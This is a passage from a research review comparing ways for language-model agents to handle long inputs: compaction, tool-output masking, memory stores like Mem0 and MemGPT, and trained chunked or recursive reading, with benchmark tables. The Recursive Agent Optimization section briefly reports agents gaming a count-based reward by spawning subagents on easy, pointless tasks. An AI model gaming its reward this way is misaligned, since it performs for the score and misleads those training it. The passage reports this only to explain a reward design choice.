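| SWE-bench, GPT 5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 88.8 | 85.0 | 84.6 | 82.4 |
| Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.2 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 48.3 | 51.8 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6 | 88.8 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| FRAMES, Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 77.3 | 79.6 | – |
| FRAMES, GPT 5.6 Sol | 90.2 | 88.7 | 86.9 | 87.1 | – |

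Across all six benchmarks, compaction at a threshold changed Opus's accuracy by −3.7 to +5.6 points and GPT's by −3.3 to +4.4. On SWE-bench, each score has a margin of error of three or four points, so most of these changes are weak evidence that compaction either helps or hurts. The exception is FRAMES, where accuracy fell at every limit for both models. An agent there has to collect facts from several articles and keep them all until the end, so a recap is more likely to leave out something the agent needs.

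The results with one action per context are the most surprising. GPT 5.6 Sol solved only 10 fewer of the 500 SWE-bench tasks (two percentage points), although its context was typically about 7,000 tokens. Software repair suits this method well because the agent's edits stay on disk, so it can look up much of what it has forgotten.

These tasks were also shorter than "long-horizon" suggests. On the five benchmarks with reported lengths, the median full history was between 7,000 and 32,000 tokens. At the 48,000-token limit, the median SWE-bench run never reached the threshold for compaction. The experiments therefore give little evidence about work whose history runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens, where repeated recaps could lose much more information.

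Smaller models handle short contexts less well. Belcak and colleagues ran five open-weight models, compressed to fit on a desktop machine, and all five lost accuracy on SWE-bench at the 16,000-token limit. Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 68.6% to 65.0%, but Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6%. Coder Next's steps were so long that it made little progress between recaps.

The reported savings of 2.2 to 8.8 times on these tasks are estimates that depend on the assumed discount for short contexts. At OpenAI's actual prices, the 16,000 limit raised the cost of GPT 5.6 Sol's SWE-bench run from $168 to $203, because the agent wrote and reread more text. The cost of Opus's run fell from $420 to $313.

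### Texts longer than the baseline's window

Belcak and colleagues then compared giving the model the full input with using context offloading, plus compaction if needed. In the table, the agents had a 16,000-token limit, except on the needle test, where the limit was 48,000.

| Test | Input length in tokens | Claude Opus 4.5, full input → agent | GPT 5.6 Sol, full input → agent |
|---|---|---|---|
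| Needle in a haystack | 16,000 to 500,000 | 60.0 → 100.0 | 80.0 → 100.0 |
| RULER | 256,000 and 500,000 | 62.5 → 95.7 | 65.5 → 96.4 |
| BABILong | 64,000 to 1 million | 67.1 → 92.0 | 70.7 → 94.0 |
| LOONG | 170,000 on average | 70.1 → 79.3 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | about 100,000 | 65.0 → 84.0 | 82.0 → 83.0 |
| Counting-Stars | 4,000 to 128,000 | 98.5 → 99.7 | 99.3 → 99.7 |
| LongBench v2 | 8,000 to 2 million words | 68.0 → 67.6 | 70.8 → 72.6 |

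The largest gains come from tests with inputs that Opus could not read in one call. Its window is 200,000 tokens, and every RULER input was longer than that. Belcak and colleagues do not explain how they handled such inputs, but their token counts for BABILong strongly suggest that the program shortened or refused many of them. BABILong puts short facts into the text of books and has 550 questions at five lengths from 64,000 to a million tokens. If the questions were spread evenly over these lengths, the inputs would average about 390,000 tokens, but Opus processed only about 131,000 per question and GPT about 126,000.

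GPT 5.6 Sol accepts about a million tokens, so it could have read nearly all of these texts. But for their cost estimates, Belcak and colleagues set its window at 272,000 tokens, the most that OpenAI's standard price covers, and they may have applied the same limit in the tests. The needle scores fit this explanation. If the 125 questions are split equally among five lengths, a model that answers every question correctly up to its limit and none beyond it would score exactly 60% or 80%.

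Selective reading still has an advantage because it works on texts of any size. But these gains don't show that a model reads worse in a long context than in a short one.

AA-LCR and Counting-Stars are fairer tests because their inputs fit in the models' context windows. AA-LCR has 100 questions that require reasoning across company reports, legal documents and similar material. As agents, GPT gained one point over its baseline and Opus gained 19, more than chance would easily explain. But the agents also reasoned more, writing about 3,000 tokens per question, while both baselines wrote fewer than 500. Extra reasoning can help a lot on long inputs. For example, it nearly doubled DeepSeek-V4-Pro's MRCR score at a million tokens. Running Opus in a single pass with the same reasoning budget would have shown how much of its gain came from the shorter context.

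Average scores on Counting-Stars, which scatters 32 numbers through a text, were already near 100, but the share of perfect answers rose from 65% to 81% for Opus and from 77% to 81% for GPT.

On LongBench v2, the baseline for Opus reused 263 million stored tokens and read only about 35,000 new tokens per question, far fewer than a typical document contains. It must have worked in many steps, so the near-equal scores compare compaction with keeping the full history, not with a single pass.

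Agents generally did not read more as documents grew. On LongBench v2 and LOONG, the total length of Opus's conversations stayed in roughly the same range whether the documents were short or very long. This suggests that the answers depended on a limited amount of text. None of the seven tests requires judging each of thousands of items separately, as counting complaints among customer messages does.

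### The coin-toss argument

Belcak and colleagues themselves describe a task on which compaction must fail. An agent repeatedly uses a tool that tosses a coin and reports the result, and then someone asks for the result of a particular toss. Any summary of limited length must eventually omit some results, and the question may be about one of them.

Jelassi and colleagues' counting argument gives a rough limit on how much a recap can store. A recap of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold about 15,600 bits, so it can't record the results of 20,000 coin tosses, however the model writes it.

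They reply that the program can save every message in a log and give the agent a tool for searching it. The context stays short, and the agent can find the 700th toss with one search. This works for lookups, and also for counting heads, which a short program can do. But if the log contains customer messages and the question is how many were complaints, the agent still has to reread all of them in pieces.

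A log also helps only if the agent knows to search it. When a recap leaves out a user's early request to avoid a certain library, nothing in the new conversation shows that the user made it. Belcak and colleagues note that agents often lose developers' preferences this way when the two work together. None of the three methods they tested kept a searchable log, so its value in practice remains to be measured.

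### Masking old tool outputs

Writing recaps may be unnecessary when most of the history consists of file contents and test results. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, found that such outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average step of SWE-agent, a program for repairing software. They compared two ways of shortening its history:

- Masking replaces every tool output more than ten steps old with a short note that the program has omitted it. The model's reasoning and commands stay.
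- Summarizing waits until 31 steps have built up, then has a model condense the oldest 21 and keeps the last ten in full.

The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, with the average cost per task.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summarizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 ($1.12) | 15.0 ($0.55) | 16.0 ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0 ($0.51) | 24.6 ($0.46) | 24.8 ($0.51) |
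| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 53.4 ($1.29) | 54.8 ($0.61) | 53.8 ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 ($0.41) | 35.6 ($0.18) | 36.0 ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4 ($0.56) | 36.4 ($0.24) | 31.4 ($0.25) |

Masking was the cheapest method in four of the five set-ups and solved about as many tasks as summarizing. Unlike summarizing, it needs no extra model call, and it starts saving after ten steps instead of 31. The old commands stay in the context, so the agent can rerun one if it needs the output.

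Gemini with reasoning was the one case where shortening the history did harm. It solved significantly fewer tasks with either method, and summarizing lowered its score by nine points. Masking only slows the growth of the context, because the reasoning and commands still accumulate, so a run of thousands of steps would eventually need compaction too. Combining the two methods cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarizing alone.

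Shorter histories don't stop an agent from repeating itself. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the history unchanged and adds a record, maintained by ordinary code, of which lines of which files the agent has seen, what it has changed since, and which commands it has run. The program shows the model a short version of this record before every step. If the agent asks for a file it has already read in full, and the file is unchanged and still in its context, the program points to the earlier copy instead of printing it again.

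With this record, GPT-5 mini solved 64.2% of SWE-bench Verified instead of 56.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 81.0% instead of 75.8%. Total costs fell by 29% and 32%, respectively. Most of the additional repairs came from checking commands before they ran, and most of the savings came from showing the record. So some of the apparent difficulty with long histories may come from earlier outputs that are no longer valid but aren't marked as such, which can also happen in a summary.

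### Repairing software in one pass or many steps

*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with a single pass on SWE-bench Verified. As an agent, the small model GPT-5-nano fixed 31 of 100 bugs, and its runs mostly stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. In the single-pass test, it received 64,000 tokens of code, including every file that needed to change, and had to write the whole fix at once. It solved none, and another small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, solved 7%.

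The agent and single-pass setups differ in more than context length. An agent can run its repair, see an error and try again. In a single pass, the model has to write a patch (a list of changes with exact line numbers) without testing it. Many of the failed patches had wrong line numbers or named files that did not exist. Raju and colleagues give no single-pass result for a shorter input, so it is unclear how much the 64,000-token length contributed to the score of zero.

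Stronger models can do far better in one pass. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) put the whole software project into the context of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older long-context model. The model solved 38% of SWE-bench Verified without tools, compared with 32% for carefully tuned agent programs.

When a project doesn't fit in the context window, a person or a program has to choose which code the model reads. Agents are not very precise at this. *CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) asked experienced developers to mark the code needed for each of 1,136 repairs and recorded what agents read. With GPT-5, the simple mini-SWE-agent viewed 61% of the necessary lines on average, but only 30% of the lines it viewed were necessary. Four agents with more elaborate designs were worse overall at choosing files and functions, and their success rates of 45% to 51% were close to mini-SWE-agent's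 47%. Agents also often viewed the right code but failed to use it in the repair.

In *Skip the Compressor*, Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested what to put into a limited context. They had a model write one patch for each of 300 recent bugs, all from different projects. Their own method shows the model a list of file names and asks it twice, independently, which files must change. It then gives the model the full text of the files named in both answers, plus short pieces of related code found by keyword search. Every other method received the same number of tokens for the same bug, about 14,000 on average with GPT-5.6 and 27,000 with Claude Opus 5.

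The table's two middle columns describe the contexts for GPT-5.6. LLMLingua-2 deletes individual tokens that a small model rates as unimportant, and LongCodeZip deletes blocks of code. SweRank is a search model trained to find the functions that a repair must change.

| Context | Lines left exactly as written | Files to change that it includes | Solved, GPT-5.6 | Solved, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
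| Whole files | 100% | 79% | 43.7% | 46.7% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 18% | 78% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| LongCodeZip | 97% | 72% | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| Keyword search for pieces of code | 100% | 58% | 29.0% | 34.0% |
| Keyword search for whole files | 100% | 50% | 34.3% | 34.0% |
| SweRank | 100% | 72% | 43.0% | 45.0% |
| The files that the real repair changed | 100% | 97% | 49.3% | 46.3% |

Keyword search often missed the right file because it favored text that resembled the bug report, such as tests and documentation. When it searched for pieces of code, 26% of the contexts for GPT-5.6 included none of the files that needed changing.

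Deleting tokens caused a different problem, because a patch must quote exactly the lines it replaces. One bug report was about error messages that lacked the letter f that Python needs before a string that contains variables. LLMLingua-2 kept the right file but deleted some of these letters and quotation marks from it. The model then tried to replace a line that did not exist, so the patch failed.

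Yang and colleagues confirmed this by deleting 20% of the tokens from every line of their own contexts while keeping the same files, which lowered the share of faults solved by 9.7 points. When LongCodeZip started from the same well-chosen files, it solved 44.7% of faults, about the same share as with whole files. A system therefore doesn't need to show whole files, as long as it picks the right ones and keeps the lines it shows intact. SweRank's results are consistent with this, since it shows whole functions and came within two points.

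The test allowed only one patch and no further reading. A full agent could reopen a file after a failed edit and recover from some of these errors, though this would take more steps. It would still have to detect that the text in its context differs from the file on disk, which the model in the example above did not do.

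## Memory stores compared with the full history

An assistant can recover what a user said months ago only from the record of their conversation, whereas a coding agent that has lost a detail can reopen the file. The record grows with every exchange. The assistant can reread all of it before each reply, or it can keep a memory store and read only what a search returns.

### From paging to extracted facts

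*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) bases its design on operating systems, which let programs use more memory than a computer has by moving data between main memory and disk. MemGPT treats the context window as main memory and databases outside the model as the disk. The window holds fixed instructions, a small block of notes that the model can rewrite, and a queue of recent messages. When the prompt reaches about 70% of the window, MemGPT warns the model, which can then copy important facts into its notes or a database. When the window is full, MemGPT replaces older messages with a summary. The removed messages stay in a searchable database, so the model can still retrieve the exact words.

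With MemGPT, GPT-4 correctly answered 92.5% of questions about earlier chats, compared with 32.1% when it saw only a summary of them. Each question drew on five sessions of about a dozen messages each. At 50 tokens a message, the average that Packer and colleagues assume elsewhere, the five sessions total only about 3,000 tokens, which GPT-4 could have read in full. The test shows that original messages are better than a summary, but it doesn't compare MemGPT with the full history.

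*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a store of short extracted facts. A user who once mentioned living in New York might later write, "We're finally settled in San Francisco."

1. Extract: a model reads the new message and the reply, along with the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation. It writes down candidate facts, such as "Lives in San Francisco".
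2. Compare: the program looks up the ten stored facts closest in meaning to each candidate. One of them should be "Lives in New York".
3. Write: the model chooses whether to add the candidate, update an existing fact, delete a fact that the candidate contradicts, or change nothing. Here San Francisco should replace New York.
4. Search: weeks later, the user asks for a dentist nearby, and the program looks for stored facts close in meaning to that question.
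5. Insert: the program puts those facts into the prompt, and the model suggests dentists in San Francisco.

Each step can fail. If the model doesn't extract the new address, the assistant will keep recommending dentists in New York. If the comparison misses the old address, the store will contain both addresses. The final search may not return any address, because a question about dentists doesn't resemble an address. Even if every step works, the assistant can't help when the user asks about a café near the old apartment, because the store no longer mentions New York.

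Mem0 has since stopped updating and deleting stored facts. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that these operations sometimes destroyed information that users needed later. The new version only adds facts. If a user moves, the store keeps both addresses, so the model can see that the user moved, though it has to work out which address is current. Mem0's score on questions about changed facts rose from 79.5 to 93.6. The redesign also improved the search, so the gain can't be attributed to ending deletion alone.

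### Accuracy

Researchers usually test memory systems on LoCoMo and LongMemEval. LoCoMo has ten long conversations between pairs of invented people. According to *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026), models wrote the conversations from character descriptions and a timeline of events, and people checked them for consistency. *LongMemEval* (2024) has 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. The questions test whether a system can recall details, combine information from different sessions, reason about dates, keep track of facts that change, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer.

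Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's *Beyond the Context Window* compared the version of Mem0 from before the redesign with giving a model the full history. It used LoCoMo, LongMemEval and PersonaMem v2, which asks about users' habits and preferences. For Mem0, the small model GPT-5-nano extracted the facts, and GPT-5-mini answered each question from the 20 facts that best matched it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

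| Test | Average history in tokens | Mem0 | GPT-5-mini, full history | GPT-OSS-120B, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 15,966 | 57.7 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| PersonaMem v2 | 22,997 | 62.5 | 69.8 | 60.5 |
| LongMemEval | 101,601 | 49.0 | 82.4 | 48.2 |

GPT-5-mini scored more than 33 points higher with the full history than with Mem0's facts on two of the tests. The lead was seven points on PersonaMem, the test that best suits a fact store because it covers habits and preferences, the kind of stable facts an extractor is designed to keep. The full history's advantage depends on how well the model reads long inputs. On LongMemEval, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did no better with the full history than GPT-5-mini did with Mem0's facts.

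Using the full history also scored higher in Chhikara and colleagues' own test on LoCoMo, though by a smaller margin. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.9 with the full conversation and 66.9 with Mem0. Mem0's advantage was speed, with a median response time of 0.7 seconds instead of 9.9. Mem0 also beat ordinary retrieval from the original text, which scored 61.0 at best. But retrieval could return only two passages, totaling at most 512 tokens in its best setting, while Mem0 supplied about 1,760.

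The redesigned Mem0 may have closed the gap. The company reports scores of 92.5 on LoCoMo and 94.4 on LongMemEval, which would match or beat the table's scores for GPT-5-mini with the full history. However, the two sets of scores come from different test set-ups, and the company gives no full-history score of its own. Its figures are also for its paid service, which includes improvements that the free version lacks.

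### The number of questions before memory is cheaper

A memory store costs money before anyone asks a question, because a model has to read the whole history to extract the facts. After that, each question is cheap. With the full history, the first question is expensive, and later ones cost less because providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for input they have recently processed and cached. For *N* questions, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculate

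full history = first question + (*N* − 1) × cached question,

memory = writing + *N* × reading.

For the average LongMemEval history, answering the first question from the full history costs $0.0265, and each cached question costs about $0.0036. Writing the memory costs $0.0437, and each question then costs $0.0013. The last column of the table shows what the full history would cost if the cache expired before every question.

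| Questions | Mem0 | Full history, cached | Full history, never cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.045 | $0.027 | $0.027 |
| 5 | $0.050 | $0.041 | $0.133 |
| 10 | $0.057 | $0.059 | $0.265 |
| 20 | $0.070 | $0.095 | $0.530 |

Memory becomes cheaper than reading the full history at the tenth question. For a history of 30,000 tokens, it becomes cheaper at the thirteenth question, and for 200,000 or 500,000 tokens, at the ninth. At these prices, it would still be the ninth for longer histories, because the cost of writing the memory grows as fast as the cost of reading the history.

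How often the user returns matters more than the length of the history. If someone asks one question a day, the cache will probably have expired each time, so memory is cheaper from the second question. However, this comparison counts right and wrong answers equally. With the LongMemEval accuracies of 49.0% and 82.4%, memory has a lower cost per correct answer only after about 37 cached questions. The calculation also assumes that the history stays the same, but in a live conversation the system must extract facts from every new exchange.

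### What extraction loses

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit give three examples of wrong answers from Mem0. One user asked how many days had passed between visits to two museums. The store recorded an interest in "art-themed day trips" but no dates, so the system answered zero instead of seven. Another user asked about a previous job. The store recorded that this person had managed interns at a startup, but not the job title, marketing specialist. A third user had gone from two yoga classes a week to three, but the store still listed two.

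Mem0 reduced about 101,600 tokens of conversation to about 2,900, and no search can recover a date that the system did not store. Extraction can also change a fact's meaning. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) cites earlier work in which memory systems dropped words such as "probably" and turned tentative reports into firm facts. A user who is thinking of moving to San Francisco could then be recorded as living there.

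These errors could come from a weak extractor or a poor search. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) isolated the effect of extraction by changing only what the system stored and keeping the search, answering model and grading the same. One version stored facts that a model had extracted, each with a short supporting quotation. The other stored the original conversation in overlapping 512-character pieces. On 699 LoCoMo questions, GPT-4o scored 28.0 with the facts, 43.9 with the original pieces and 59.9 with the whole conversation. On LongMemEval, it scored 45.4 with the facts and 67.4 with the original pieces.

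A stronger extractor did not close the gap, and supplying 60 facts per question instead of 15 raised the LoCoMo score only to 29.2. An had built the fact-based system, so any bias would probably have favored it. The fact store did better in artificial conversations whose planted facts matched the extractor's categories, passing 81% of questions that combined several facts, compared with about 25% for the original pieces. The system was also better at declining questions that couldn't be answered from the conversation when it used facts instead of the original pieces.

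On LongMemEval, the original pieces scored higher than the full history's 60.6, though a different model graded that result. This fits Chroma's finding that models answered questions about past chats better when they were given only the relevant parts. A store that reliably found the right passages could therefore be both cheaper and more accurate than the full history.

Extracted facts are easier to search than raw dialogue, where one statement may be spread over several messages. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) confirms this but finds that extracted facts lose 14.5% more information than the original dialogue, based on how many words of the correct answers each contained. A system can get both benefits by searching the facts and then giving the model the original text they came from. *LongMemEval* recommends a version of this, adding extracted facts to the search index. Simply storing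 the facts alongside the original pieces of text did not help in An's test, where the combination scored 42.5 on LoCoMo, about the same as the original pieces alone.

*AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) also found that searching the original messages worked best on LoCoMo. This search retrieved the right session 57% of the time, while summaries and a graph of people and events almost never did. The evidence is weaker because the test used one small model, which seldom answered correctly even when given the right session.

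### A complete log that the agent can search with code

Belcak and colleagues had suggested giving agents a searchable log of everything they do, but had not tested one. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a log on games from ARC-AGI-3, which has 25 public games whose rules the player must discover by experiment. After every action, the program adds the action, the agent's plan, the score and the complete board to a text file. The agent can search this file with text patterns or Python programs it writes.

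The comparison agent had the same tools but no log. It could save notes and boards in files, and it used about 30% of its tool calls to do so. The experiment therefore compares a complete record with what the agent chose to save, not with a fact store like Mem0. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it. Across the models tested, the log added 18 points on average. The gain was smaller in a variant that kept only the last 25 actions.

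The log helped most when the current board didn't reveal the rules. In one game, the player moves two blocks at once through a maze. The agent with the log wrote a program that imitated the game, used it to plan routes of more than 50 moves, and scored 100% in all five runs. The other agent averaged 34.2%. On puzzles where the board showed nearly everything, both agents did well.

The agent also needed good tools to use the log. When it could only open and read files, it scored 23.1%, no better than the comparison agent with all its tools. Pattern search raised this to 27.2% and Python to 38.3%. The agent didn't need a large context. When Fox and colleagues had the program compact the conversation at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, the score stayed about the same with the log, at 44.3%, but fell without it.

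In NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent, the agent played five games in a row and kept its log between games. The score is the estimated chance that a human player who got that far would win. After the first game, GPT-5.6 scored only slightly higher with the log than without it. After five games, its best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

Some of the logs were over 320,000 lines long, and Fox and colleagues say the history available to an agent exceeded 10 million tokens. But a game log is unusually easy to search because every entry has the same format. Conversations are harder to search. For example, a search for "moved" or "address" would miss "We're finally settled in San Francisco."

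### Four kinds of memory task

Recalling a fact is only one use of a long record. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, built MemoryAgentBench to test four abilities:

- Accurate retrieval means finding the passage that answers a question.
- Test-time learning means picking up a new task from examples in the record, such as sorting bank customers' requests into 77 categories.
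- Long-range understanding covers summarizing a novel or solving a detective story.
- Selective forgetting means using the newer of two contradictory facts.

Each system receives the text in pieces and must store them before it gets the questions. The systems in the first five rows of the table use GPT-4o-mini. HippoRAG-v2 is a retrieval system that also links related passages in a graph.

| System | Accurate retrieval | Test-time learning | Long-range understanding | Selective forgetting |
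|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 128,000 tokens in context | 49.2 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 25.0 |
| Keyword search | 60.5 | 44.5 | 35.6 | 25.5 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | 65.1 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 29.5 |
| MemGPT | 34.3 | 40.8 | 22.4 | 15.5 |
| Mem0 | 32.6 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, latest 400,000 tokens in context | 74.4 | 48.6 | 66.2 | 53.0 |

Among the systems that use GPT-4o-mini, retrieval scores highest on finding passages and, narrowly, on forgetting, while keeping the text in context scores highest on test-time learning and understanding. Across all the models tested, the top score on each ability comes from a system that keeps the text in context. GPT-5-mini has the top score on three of the four abilities, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the top score on test-time learning, at 53.9.

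The retrieval tests put GPT-4o-mini at a disadvantage when it works from the full text, because the texts average 197,000 to 534,000 tokens and the program keeps only the last 128,000. GPT-4.1-mini has a window of a million tokens, so it allows a fairer comparison. It scored higher with the whole text than with keyword search, both at choosing the next event in a novel (82.6 against 76.4) and at summarizing novels (41.9 against 19.4).

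The result was reversed when facts changed. In this test, the model is given a long list of numbered facts, some of which contradict earlier ones, and is told that higher numbers are newer. GPT-4.1-mini answered 51% of simple questions correctly with keyword search and 36% with the whole list, probably because search puts the old and new versions of a fact next to each other, while they can be far apart in the full list.

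Mem0 got 18% of these questions right, even though it could delete outdated facts. It received the text in pieces of 4,096 tokens, compared with 512 for keyword search, so each extraction had to handle many facts at once. Mem0 was also designed for conversations rather than lists of facts. No system got more than 28% right on questions that depended on several facts. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 80% on such questions with a list of 6,000 tokens, but 14% with 32,000.

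### Histories longer than the window

Most of these tests are too short to show whether a memory store is better once a history no longer fits in the window. Reported average lengths for LoCoMo range from about 9,000 to 26,000 tokens. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, and also An, used LongMemEval histories of 100,000 to 115,000 tokens. A model with a million-token window can read either in full. In MemoryAgentBench, only the film recommendation task, at 1.44 million tokens, exceeds such a window. LongMemEval also has a version of about 1.5 million tokens.

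*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAM, a benchmark for longer histories. It has 2,000 questions about 100 artificial conversations, which range from about 100,000 to 10 million tokens. Some older tests join unrelated chats, which makes the relevant part easier to find. In BEAM, a model first plans a continuous story about one user, and the longest conversations link ten such plans.

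Even models with million-token windows did much worse as the conversations grew. Tavakoli and colleagues used a system that combines a searchable index of the full conversation, the latest messages and a running page of notes, so it keeps the original record as well as extracts from it. It improved on the best alternative by 3.5% to 12.7% on average, depending on the model.

Mem0 reports that its redesigned memory system scored 64.1 on BEAM at a million tokens and 48.6 at 10 million. The system supplied about 6,900 tokens per question, or 0.07% of the longest conversations. That was enough for following a user's preferences, which scored 88.3 at a million tokens and 90.4 at 10 million. But the score for putting events in order fell from 53.6 to 20.2, and the score for reasoning about time fell from 61.8 to 16.3. The company attributes the overall decline to similar content recurring throughout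 a long history, which makes the right memory harder to pick out. It gives no score for a model that reads the full history, even at a million tokens.

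## Training models to divide their own input

Recursive scaffolds often fail because the model uses them badly. With deeper recursion, the models that Wang tested made redundant subcalls, and other models returned a plan instead of an answer. None of these models had been trained to use the scaffold. If that is the cause, training should remove most of the failures. Training will help much less if the failures come from dividing the input itself, for example because a piece makes no sense without the text before it.

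### Book summaries with GPT-3

Training for divided reading is older than million-token windows. At OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, taught GPT-3 to summarize whole novels, although its window held only 2,048 tokens:

1. A program cuts the book into short pieces, and the model summarizes each one. The program also supplies the summaries of earlier pieces, so that the model has some idea of the story so far.
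2. The program joins the summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and the model summarizes each group.
3. This continues until one summary is left. Books of several hundred thousand words took three rounds of combining.

People first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then repeatedly chose the better of two summaries it had written. Each comparison covered only a short text, so nobody had to read the whole book. Judging summaries of whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. After training on only the opening pieces of each book and the first summary that combined them, the model could already summarize the rest.

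About 5% of the books got a summary as good as a person's. The other summaries often left out important details or missed the broader context. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir, by a version of the model trained only on examples, mentions a woman named Laura and her cancer without explaining who she is. The detail presumably made sense in its original passage. The program decided where to divide the text, and the model could not go back to the text for details that an earlier summary had left out.

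### A memory rewritten after every chunk

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, also fixed the division in advance, but trained the model to decide what to carry from one piece to the next. MemAgent uses a window of about 8,000 tokens:

1. The model receives the question and the first 5,000 tokens of the text. It writes a memory of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The next call contains the question, that memory and the next 5,000 tokens. The model writes a new memory, which replaces the old one.
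3. After the last chunk, the model answers from the question and the memory alone.

A text of 3.5 million tokens takes about 700 calls, and the computation grows in proportion to the length. A fact in the first chunk has to remain through every later rewrite. If each rewrite had a 0.1% chance of losing the fact, it would reach the end only about half the time.

The model learns to write memories by reinforcement learning, without examples of good ones. It attempts each problem several times, and a program checks only the final answers. An attempt's score is its result (1 if correct, 0 if not) minus the average result for that problem. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, each success scores 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes everything the model wrote in successful attempts more likely, including all the memories, and everything in failed attempts less likely.

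The test used HotpotQA questions, which require connecting several facts, with the relevant articles placed among unrelated ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The models in the last two rows read the whole text at once. They are the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B, from which the larger MemAgent was made, and a version its developers trained for a million-token window.

| Model | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 | 224,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
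|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent, 14 billion parameters | 80.5 | 81.3 | 77.3 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
| MemAgent, 7 billion parameters | 81.3 | 79.7 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.0 | 44.5 | 21.9 | 2.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B, million-token version | 60.2 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | – |

The scores are consistent with 128 questions at each length, which would give a margin of error of seven or eight points. MemAgent's decline is small relative to that margin and far smaller than the decline of either model that read the text in one pass. MemAgent also did no worse when one fact was at the very start of the text and the other at the very end.

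Without training, the same chunk-by-chunk procedure beat reading the whole text, but its accuracy still fell substantially as texts grew. On five sets of shorter question-answering problems, the untrained procedure helped little or lowered scores. The trained 14B version averaged 51.0 on these sets, compared with 42.0 for ordinary Qwen2.5-14B.

The 3.5-million-token result comes from questions built by the same method as the training problems. These questions also suit a small memory, since the model knows the question before it starts reading and needs only a few facts. Given the 10,000 customer messages, MemAgent could keep a running count of complaints, but its 1,024-token memory couldn't hold the names of 3,000 customers who complained. It also has to reread the whole input for each new question.

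### Training recursive language models

In a recursive language model (RLM), the model decides how to divide its input and writes code to do it. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to do this by imitating a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. They ran the larger model as an RLM on 750 long-text problems, which produced 2,250 runs. They discarded runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, removed turns too long for the small model, and used a program to correct common mistakes in the scaffold's commands. About 1,000 runs remained. They trained the small model only on turns from the root, the top-level model that issues subcalls, reasoning that a subcall is an ordinary question that a capable model can already answer. Training took 48 H100 hours.

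Across the four tasks in the main comparison, the trained model beat untrained Qwen3-8B in the same scaffold by a median of 28% in relative terms, so a score of 20 would rise to about 26. It also made fewer mistakes, and its runs cost much less. The training problems came from a different benchmark, so the model had learned something general. But part of what it learned may just have been how to use the scaffold's commands, which even Qwen3-Coder had often misused.

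In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion parameters on MRCR, the test with several near-identical requests. The training conversations had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and two such requests, and the improvement carried over to conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens with eight requests. This is less surprising than it would be for a model that reads the input in a single pass, because code that lists every matching request and prints the reply to the third works equally well on a short conversation and a long one.

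In both experiments, training concentrated on the root. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained every agent in the tree. All are copies of one model, and each can start further copies. An agent's reward is

own success + λ × (share of its subagents that succeeded).

With λ = 0.4, an agent earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3 if it solves its task and three of its four subagents succeed. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the subagents had succeeded. The reward uses the share of subagents that succeed because rewarding the number led agents in a crafting game to start more and more subagents on easy, pointless tasks, and their success rate collapsed.

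Gandhi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on *Oolong*'s game transcripts of up to about 60,000 tokens. For part of training, the main agent printed the whole transcript into its own context and ran out of space, but it later went back to handing out pieces. On 650 questions about transcripts of roughly 55,000 to 175,000 tokens, the model scored 0.320 out of 1, compared with 0.203 for a single agent trained for the same task. At the longest length, the scores were 0.249 and 0.129.

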